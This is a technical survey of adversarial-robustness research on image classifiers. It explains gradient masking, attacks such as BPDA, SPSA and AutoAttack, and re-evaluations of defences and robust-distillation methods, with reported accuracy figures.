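Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking in their work on substitute models and applied it to more than distillation. Their simplest example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output jumps from one class to another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the classifier still often fool the original.

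They also found the effect in networks trained on FGSM examples. When FGSM changed each pixel by 0.3, an MNIST network trained on changes of 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of the examples made directly on it, but 38.54% of those made on a substitute model. Training on changes of 0.3 removed most of this gap.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explained the flaw in gradient masking with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient disappears. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats.

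Adversarial training with a one-step attack can mask gradients by accident. The training loss falls if the network learns to classify strong adversarial examples correctly, but it also falls if the gradient near each image points in an unhelpful direction, because the attack then produces weak examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes the second outcome as a degenerate minimum and, to avoid it, generates some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks. This made networks much more robust to transferred attacks, but white-box attacks with several steps or a random start still fooled them.

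### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Some defences mask gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients, distinguished three kinds, and developed attacks that overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the defence is not differentiable or because of numerical problems. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Many such defences place a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f to clean up the image. Since g(x) stays close to x, the attacker can run g normally but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient:

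$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The general version of this method is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It keeps the real layer when computing the network's output and replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. The gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Attacks that also use the smooth function to compute the output are much less effective or fail completely.

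Stochastic gradients occur when a defence randomly alters the image or the network each time it runs. A gradient from one run suits only that run's random choices. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead attacks the average output over all random transformations t, using the fact that

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

In practice, the attacker averages the gradients from several runs at each step.

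Vanishing or exploding gradients typically occur when a defence runs an optimisation loop before it classifies the image, such as one that finds the closest image a generative model can produce. Differentiating through every step of the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over z. The attack then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

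### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had chosen.

The following accuracies are for six of the seven defenses. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, used an attack with only one gradient step.

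| Defence | Dataset | Main problem | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | one-step test only | 0% |
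| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | over 95% | 55% |

The seventh was a method for detecting adversarial examples from their distances to neighbouring images. Its inventors had not intended it as a defence. Without trying to evade the detector, Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as harmless.

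Thermometer encoding shows why a re-test needs a baseline. The method turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30% accuracy under BPDA, while the baseline, adversarial training alone, kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used during training was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

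The two defences without obfuscated gradients held up. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, also trains the model to produce similar logits for a clean image and its attacked version. Its original evaluation used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the usual one. The re-test gave 15%, while ordinary adversarial training reaches over 70% at that limit.

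### Attacks without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions at about the same time by a different route. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, they defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack measures. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

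To find such examples they used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1, and evaluates the loss f on both sides of the current image:

$$g = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

The average of many such estimates gives a rough direction to move in. Non-differentiable layers do not stop the attack, and because δ is a small but finite distance, the attack can detect changes in the loss that are not reflected in the exact gradient at x. It needs a very large number of evaluations.

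SPSA reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet, and that of PixelDefend from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10. The 75% differs from the starting figure given above because Uesato and colleagues measured it under a transferred FGSM attack. BPDA and SPSA, two unrelated attacks, left PixelDefend with almost the same accuracy.

Adversarial training passed again. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports the same pattern for a stronger model, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA.

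### Warning signs

Masking often produces results that should be impossible if the attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs.

An attack with many steps should be more effective than one with a single step. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points to a similar reversal in networks trained on one-step attacks, where a one-step attack with a random start was more effective than a two-step attack.

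White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. But in its original paper, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack and only 67% under a black-box attack that used examples transferred from another network. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, argue that gradient masking makes black-box tests necessary even after a white-box evaluation. They tested nine later defences this way and found that seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

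If the attacker may change the image without limit, the attack should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. The original white-box attack on Defense-GAN had no such limit but fooled even the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time, which was evidence that the attack was faulty.

A larger limit on the size of the change should also raise the success rate, since it allows every change that a smaller limit allows and more. Finally, random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Random search uses no information about the model, so its success would mean that the gradient is misleading the attack.

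Carlini and colleagues recommend a gradient-free attack such as SPSA as a further check. They advise comparing it with the gradient attack image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. They warn that a defence can pass every item on their checklist and still be ineffective. Randomised models, for example, can defeat gradient-free attacks too.

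### Weak attacks on usable gradients

A robustness figure can also be too high because the attack uses the available gradients poorly. The winning defence in a 2017 competition, the high-level guided denoiser, used a neural network to clean images before classification. Its "white-box" evaluation created adversarial images using the classifier alone, then tested them on the full defence. In a replication by Uesato and colleagues, the defence scored 75% on ImageNet. Uesato and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which was possible because both were differentiable, and accuracy fell to 0%.

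Less obvious mistakes in the attack settings can add several points to measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran many versions of PGD on the same published networks, so the effect of each mistake can be measured separately. The examples below include a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with their form of adversarial training, which needs less computation, and one that Pang and colleagues trained with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss. The comparison of step counts comes from tests by Mądry and colleagues.

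| Weakness | Network | Accuracy in the weaker test | Accuracy in the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% (7 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Poor step size | Shafahi, CIFAR-10 | 48.83% (2ε) | 44.45% (ε/10) |
| No restarts | Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% (one run) | 89.40% (five restarts) |
| Unsuitable loss | Pang, CIFAR-10 | 56.04% (cross-entropy) | 44.41% (logit gap) |
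| Averaging over attacks | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 46.72% (mean of four) | 44.04% (worst case per image) |

More steps help only until the attack converges, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. But Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often converges to a poor solution, and that the best step size varies between networks. A large step of 2ε was a bad choice for Shafahi and colleagues' network and most others. It was the best choice for a few networks, which Croce and Hein consider a sign of gradient masking. They reason that PGD with such large steps behaves like a partly guided random search, which works better only if the gradient is unreliable.

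Restarts gave a small gain in this example, as expected if most starting points lead to similar results. The choice of loss mattered far more. Another of Pang and colleagues' networks had 85.73% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.54% with the logit gap that Carlini and Wagner had introduced. Such a case could arguably be called either masking or weak testing, because the cross-entropy gradient is useless, as it was for distilled networks with their saturated softmax, but an attacker can easily succeed by switching to another loss.

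The last row concerns scoring. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it, and robust accuracy is the share of images that meet this test. Averaging the network's accuracy across the four attacks gives too high a figure, because the weak attacks raise the average. Even the strongest single attack, which left accuracy at 44.28%, missed some adversarial examples that another attack found.

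### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Some defences changed the logits or the training targets, as distillation does, but had no robust teacher. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed several in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The method of that name adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits z of a clean image and those of its attacked version:

$$\lambda \, \| z(x) - z(x') \|_2^2$$

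Adversarial logit pairing resembles the second term of TRADES, but compares logits instead of probabilities. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing take less compute. Logit squeezing needs no adversarial examples and penalises large logits, while clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of randomly paired clean images.

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under a targeted white-box PGD attack from 1.5%, the previous best, to 27.9%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for longer under the same threat model and measured an accuracy of 0.6%. They also found that the loss around each image was bumpier than in an ordinary network, which helps explain why a short attack had failed.

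Mosbach and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that logit squeezing and clean logit pairing made adversarial examples harder to find without making the networks robust. Adversarial logit pairing could provide some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. Cascade adversarial training had used a similar penalty, and its modest claim held up because its inventors had tested it properly.

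### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others, whereas a teacher's soft labels can give each wrong class a different probability. In 2019, *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reported that these two methods, combined with random noise, often made networks more robust than adversarial training did.

Several defences combined softened labels with some form of adversarial training. Bilateral adversarial training alters both the image and its label. Feature scattering moves a batch of images away from the originals in the network's internal representation and uses smoothed labels. Adversarial interpolation mixes the labels of two images. All three reported far higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than standard adversarial training, but Croce and Hein's tests left less than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network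 kept:

| Defence | Reported | Cross-entropy attack | Gradient-free attack | Worst case over four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

For three of these networks, the gradient-free attack beat the cross-entropy attack, one of the warning signs. The first bilateral network did not show this sign, even though half of its reported robustness was not real. The defences still provided some robustness, since an ordinary network would have scored close to zero. But they were less robust than the baseline, in exchange for clean accuracies of about 90% to 93%, compared with 87% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

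Each defence also changed how it generated training images, so these results do not isolate the effect of the labels. One comparison suggests that the labels mattered. An untargeted attack left the feature-scattering network with 48.96% accuracy, while an attack that targeted nine wrong classes in turn left it with 37.29%. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two points. If training treats all wrong classes alike, none of them may stand out as a target, and an untargeted attack may keep switching between them.

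### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) offers another explanation of why attacks fail on such networks even though their gradients neither vanish nor break. The logit gap has two parts, the highest wrong logit and the correct one, and its gradient is the difference between their gradients:

$$\nabla_x \left( \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y \right) = \nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_y$$

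Suppose that at some pixel the gradient of the correct logit is 10 and that of the wrong logit is 1. The wrong gradient minus the correct one is −9, so PGD darkens the pixel, which lowers both logits. If the correct logit's gradient dominates in this way at most pixels, nearly all of PGD's steps go toward lowering that logit, and PGD may never find a direction that raises a wrong logit enough to exceed it.

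The paper's margin decomposition attack deals with this by first optimising one of the two parts of the logit gap alone, which moves the image to a different region, and then optimising the full gap. It alternates between the two parts across restarts. Among the first twelve defences tested, those with label smoothing were especially prone to imbalanced gradients, and the new attack lowered their measured robustness by over 23% compared with PGD. A later version of the study covered 24 defences, and the attack beat the best single existing attack by more than 1% on 11 of them.

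Adversarial distillation also trains on soft labels. A robust teacher's labels carry more information than smoothed labels, so the students might not have the same problem, but a good score under PGD alone cannot rule it out.

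## 2019–2021: students trained to copy a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues used adversarially trained teachers, whereas defensive distillation had started from an ordinary teacher with no robustness to pass on. They wanted robust networks small enough for mobile devices, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, mostly on CIFAR-10.

### Distillation on clean images

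The first experiments used ordinary distillation, in which the student trains only on clean images. The control teacher was an ordinary ResNet-18 distilled at temperature 30, and its students had 0% robust accuracy. When the teacher was instead an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% robust accuracy, a ResNet-18 student reached 40.13%. A student using MobileNetV2, a lightweight architecture with about a fifth as many parameters, reached 38.21%.

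Robustness transferred best when the loss contained only the teacher's soft labels (α = 1). Giving the correct labels a weight of just 0.01 lowered MobileNetV2's robust accuracy to 28.36%. A weight of 0.05 lowered it to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%.

The student's robustness also depended on the choice of teacher. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, had 45.75% robust accuracy, but its MobileNetV2 student had only 5.46%. A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES had 56.61%, and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the teacher had 28.36% robust accuracy and the student had 1.30%.

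The student with 5.46% robust accuracy classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.41% for its teacher, so it can't have copied the teacher closely on new images. Perhaps the large teacher had nearly memorised the training images, so its soft labels were close to the plain labels and added little information. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this, and most work on why some robust teachers perform poorly dates from 2025 or later.

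Two re-tests of clean-image distillation found almost no robustness. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Wide ResNet student had 0.21% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 0% under AutoAttack. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) reports 1.22% for a ResNet-50 student under a strong ℓ2-limited form of PGD, compared with 48.49% for adversarial training. However, both re-tests appear to have kept the correct labels in the loss, and Goldblum and colleagues had already found that this destroys most of the transfer. It is therefore unclear how much of the original 38.21% would survive AutoAttack.

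### How ARD works

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) adds attacks on the student to the training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\left(S_\theta^t(x), y\right)\right]$$

$$\text{with} \quad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\left(S_\theta^t(x+\delta'), y\right)$$

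where S is the student with weights θ, T is now the teacher, t is the temperature and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. For each batch of images, training takes four steps:

1. Starting from a random point within the limit, run ten steps of PGD against the student's current weights to raise its loss on the correct label.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels for the clean images.
3. Compute the student's probabilities for the attacked images and their KL divergence from the teacher's soft labels.
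4. Update the student's weights to reduce this divergence.

Most of the experiments set α to 1, so the correct labels are used only to guide the attack. The loss then resembles the second term of the TRADES loss, but the target is the teacher's output on the clean image instead of the student's own.

The teacher processes only clean images. When Goldblum and colleagues used its output on attacked images as the target instead, both clean and robust accuracy fell. They also tried an attack that maximised the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, which lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

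### What the teacher adds

The table compares MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10, all from the same study:

| Training method | Teacher, PGD-20 | Student, clean | Student, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | 0% | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, adversarially trained MobileNetV2 teacher | 46.90% | 81.22% | 47.95% |
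| ARD, adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher | 44.46% | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, TRADES Wide ResNet teacher | 56.61% | 82.63% | 50.42% |

With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, ARD raised the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%. But most of an ARD student's robustness comes from the attacks during training, since even a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.61%. A better baseline for measuring the teacher's contribution is the best MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher, which had 46.90%. The best ARD student exceeded it by 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 4.8 points, from 22.80% to 27.64%.

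Some students were more robust than their teachers. To test whether the difference in architecture was responsible, Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, and robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. The improvement therefore didn't require a change of architecture, but they offered no other explanation for it.

An ARD student can score higher than its teacher because it also trains against attacks. This teacher was also weak for its size, scoring below the adversarially trained MobileNetV2 despite having about five times as many parameters. In Lee and Chung's later comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 48.81% without a teacher. Measured against that network, the student's gain falls from 6.8 points to about 2.4, although the training settings differed.

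Robust overfitting may also have widened the gap, because Goldblum and colleagues trained for 100 epochs after the first learning-rate cut and do not mention early stopping. If soft labels reduce robust overfitting, ARD's lead would be smaller against a baseline stopped at its best checkpoint.

A later baseline was much stronger. In *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023), a MobileNetV2 trained with TRADES reached 50.49% under PGD-20, about the same as the best ARD student in the original paper. The 2023 paper's ARD student scored 52.16% with one teacher but only 48.26% with a more robust one. ARD therefore beat TRADES by 1.7 points with the first teacher and lost to it by 2.2 with the second. The three models ranked in the same order under AutoAttack.

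### Does the flaw of defensive distillation return?

Like defensive distillation, ARD uses a high temperature during training and returns to 1 afterwards, but this doesn't enlarge the student's logits in the same way. In defensive distillation, the teacher also trained at a high temperature, which enlarged its logits, and the student copied them. An ARD teacher comes from normal adversarial training, and the loss divides both networks' logits by t. If the teacher's logits for an image are 5, 3 and 1, a student with the same logits matches the teacher exactly at any temperature.

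The experiments support this. With the TRADES Wide ResNet as the teacher, the ARD student reached 49.57% at temperature 1 and 50.42% at temperature 30, whereas defensive distillation had given almost no apparent protection at temperature 1. Students of ordinary teachers also trained at temperature 30, and PGD fooled them on every image, which would be unlikely if enlarged logits had removed the gradients.

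Adversarial training can still mask gradients by accident if its attack is too weak, as networks trained on FGSM examples had shown. ARD's ten steps from a random start reduce this risk. Goldblum and colleagues also ran longer attacks on the best student and on the adversarially trained baseline:

| Attack | Adversarial training | ARD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.90% | 50.42% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 100 restarts | 46.79% | 50.30% |
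| PGD, 1,000 steps | 46.51% | 49.98% |

The lead stayed at about 3.5 points, so PGD-20 stopping too early does not explain it. DeepFool, which moves towards the nearest decision boundary, and a 20-step version of FGSM with momentum were both weaker attacks than PGD.

All of these attacks depend on the student's gradients, and the original tests included no gradient-free attack and no examples transferred from another network. This matters because several defences with smoothed labels had looked robust under cross-entropy attacks but lost 20 points or more in Croce and Hein's tests. A teacher's soft labels could have a milder version of the same effect, and even a small drop could erase a lead of 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network scored about that much lower under AutoAttack than under 1,000-step PGD. The original tests made it unlikely that ARD's robustness was mostly gradient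 masking, and AutoAttack results later confirmed that it was not, but the original tests could not show how much the teacher had added.

### Training without attacks

ARD took about 41 hours to train on one graphics card, the same as adversarial training, while clean-image distillation took 5 hours. Goldblum and colleagues developed a faster version that updates the attack and the student's weights from the same gradient computation. This version also took about 5 hours, but its best student had only 37.07% robust accuracy. Other groups tried to train robust students without generating attacks during training, by having the student copy more than the teacher's soft labels.

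Leaving out the attacks also removes a safeguard. Adversarial training with PGD makes a student classify the adversarial examples that a multi-step attack finds. A student trained only on clean images can end up with useless gradients, and nothing in its training will correct this.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes a method that transfers robustness through the training images. It reports that ordinary training on a modified dataset can produce a much more robust classifier. To modify an image x, the method starts from an unrelated image and adjusts it until its activations in the last hidden layer of a robust network match those of x. This is meant to keep only the features that the robust network uses.

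Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, created such a dataset from CIFAR-10 and trained a small convolutional network on it. The network had 52.91% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 31.49% for the same architecture with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 26.18%. The gradients around correctly classified images had almost vanished, and the network was extremely confident about nearly every image. Defensive distillation had caused the same symptoms, but this method did not use a temperature.

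*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that Tsilivis and colleagues left out the usual data augmentation, such as random crops and flips. But its own tests with AutoAttack also found only limited robustness.

### Matching input gradients: IGAM

In adversarially trained networks, the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, or input gradients, loosely resemble the object in the image, while in ordinary networks they look like noise. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used this difference in a method called input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's, and trained the student to fool it. The student's loss is

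$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}} L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}} \, \| J_S - J_T \|_2^2$$

where J_S and J_T are the two networks' input gradients for the same clean image. L_adv is low when the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

The teacher can come from a different task. Chan and colleagues retrained only its last layer on the new dataset and resized, cropped or padded the images to fit its input. They tested Wide ResNet students on CIFAR-10 with teachers trained on MNIST or on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

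| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 67.8% | 63.6% | 43.5% | not reported |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, resized images | 88.7% | 54.0% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, learned upscaling | 93.2% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, random padding | 88.3% | 35.8% | 43.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |

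The student with resized images looks the most credible, since its accuracy had nearly levelled off by 100 steps. With learned upscaling, accuracy was still falling at 100 steps. The MNIST result is also doubtful because accuracy dropped by 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, and the test stopped there. That teacher had only 0.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it had hardly any robustness to transfer on this task. For the student with random padding, a single FGSM step reduced accuracy more than 100 steps of PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

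Longer attacks probably did so well partly because IGAM matches gradients only at the clean image, while PGD also uses gradients at nearby points. Chan and colleagues argue that IGAM gives the student the teacher's upper bound on robustness, but a high upper bound doesn't guarantee robustness, so their theoretical argument doesn't rule out this explanation. They published before AutoAttack existed, and Awais and colleagues left IGAM's AutoAttack score blank in their later comparison.

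### A direct gradient penalty: KDIGA

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, dropped the discriminator. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a penalty to the usual distillation loss:

$$\lambda \, \left\| \nabla_x \ell(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \ell(T(x), y) \right\|_2$$

A KDIGA student is provably at least as robust as its teacher if the student's loss is zero on every example and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. A linear function is determined by its value and slope at one point, so two networks that have the same value and slope at a point in that region are identical throughout it.

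Real networks do not meet these conditions. Shao and colleagues therefore derived a second bound that allows for departures from linearity. It limits the difference between the student's and teacher's losses under attack. On CIFAR-10, the student's departure from linearity alone came to about 4.9 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so this bound is too loose to guarantee a correct prediction.

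With a TRADES teacher, KDIGA gave a MobileNetV2 student 17.81% accuracy under PGD-20, up from 5.97% with plain distillation. Shao and colleagues called this comparable to ARD, which scored 20.73% in their tests, but they gave the correct labels half the weight in ARD's loss. Goldblum and colleagues had reached 50.42% using only the teacher's labels. Shao and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out the correct labels makes the student more robust, but rejected this setting because it lowers clean accuracy.

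The ImageNet tests of KDIGA did include AutoAttack, with 1,000 test images and much smaller limits on pixel changes. A ResNet-18 student had 37.5% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 31.9% under AutoAttack when pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale. At a limit of 0.01, accuracy fell to 9.2% under PGD and 3.9% under AutoAttack. KDIGA thus provided some real robustness, but mostly to very small changes.

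Gradient matching can also help a student that already trains against attacks, but the results depend on how it is done. When Shao and colleagues added their penalty to ARD on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 20.73% to 25.85%, and to 27.50% when they compared both outputs and gradients on attacked images. Lee and colleagues tried a direct gradient penalty on CIFAR-100 with thirteen different weights. At best, it raised ARD's AutoAttack accuracy from 24.77% to 25.33%, and large weights lowered it. They attributed this to the penalty being hard to optimise, since small weights failed to align the gradients and large ones disrupted the rest of the training. Their own method matches gradients indirectly, by comparing how much each network's output changes between an image with the adversarial change added and the same image with it subtracted. This aligned the gradients better and raised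 ARD's AutoAttack accuracy to 28.79%.

### Matching internal features: MixACM

Awais and colleagues had the student copy the teacher's internal features. Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, and each channel responds to a particular pattern. Adversarial examples often activate channels that clean images rarely do, and adversarial training reduces this effect. MixACM takes the highest activation in each channel, collects these values into a vector a for each block of layers, and penalises the difference between teacher and student:

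$$\sum_i \left\| \frac{a_i^T}{\|a_i^T\|_2} - \frac{a_i^S}{\|a_i^S\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

Because each vector is divided by its length, only the relative strength of the channels matters. The student also learns from soft labels and trains on mixup images, which are weighted averages of two training images. Feature matching is essential for robustness. A Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with soft labels alone had 0.21% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 48.38% for feature matching alone.

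The full MixACM method reached 90.76% accuracy on clean images, 56.65% under 100-step PGD and 53.93% under AutoAttack. The published TRADES network of the same architecture was slightly less robust, with 53.08% under AutoAttack, and much less accurate on clean images, with 84.92%. A newer form of adversarial training in the same comparison was more robust than both, reaching 56.17% under AutoAttack.

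The advantage was smaller when Awais and colleagues distilled a Wide ResNet-28-10 into a shallower Wide ResNet-16-10:

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 83.90% | 47.55% | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MixACM | 89.93% | 48.09% | 43.64% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training | 60.29% | 24.94% | 21.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MixACM | 59.35% | 28.24% | 22.02% |

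On CIFAR-100, the MixACM student's lead over an adversarially trained network shrank from 3.3 points under PGD-20 to less than 0.1 under AutoAttack. The choice of loss explains most of the drop. The student kept 27.96% accuracy against a component of AutoAttack that used cross-entropy, but only 22.02% against a version with a loss based on logits. The same change lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than 3 points. PGD-20 overestimated the student's robustness more than the other network's, but there was no sign that the student's gradients were useless to an attacker, because the gradient-free attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's components. On CIFAR-10, MixACM was slightly less robust than adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was six points higher.

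MixACM failed on very small students. A Wide ResNet-10-1 with about 0.2% of its teacher's parameters had 1.15% accuracy under PGD-20 when trained with MixACM, compared with 38.85% when trained adversarially.

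## 2020: how AutoAttack works and what it found

By 2020 researchers had plenty of advice on how to test a defence, but they still had to use their judgement to choose a loss, a step size and a number of restarts for each new network, and the defence was usually their own. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues overestimated robustness. To remove these choices, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every network and dataset. Two groups that test the same network should therefore get almost the same figure.

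Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD without a fixed step size, and one also replaces the cross-entropy loss. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, search in different ways and can succeed on networks where PGD fails.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, and reduces it when progress stalls. Each update computes an ordinary PGD step z and then combines it with the previous move:

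$$z^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here f is the loss, η the step size and P the projection back into the permitted set. Croce and Hein set α to 0.75, so a quarter of the previous move carries over into the next. This momentum steadies the search while the steps are still large.

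The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With the standard 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

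The second condition detects cycles. An attack might raise the loss slightly in each of nine steps and lose the whole gain in the tenth, over and over. Since 90% of its steps raise the loss, the first condition would never apply, although the attack makes no overall progress.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. It therefore explores the whole permitted region at first and later refines the best image it has found. The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so a longer attack explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly but ends up higher. PGD with a fixed step size gains much less from extra steps because its loss soon levels off.

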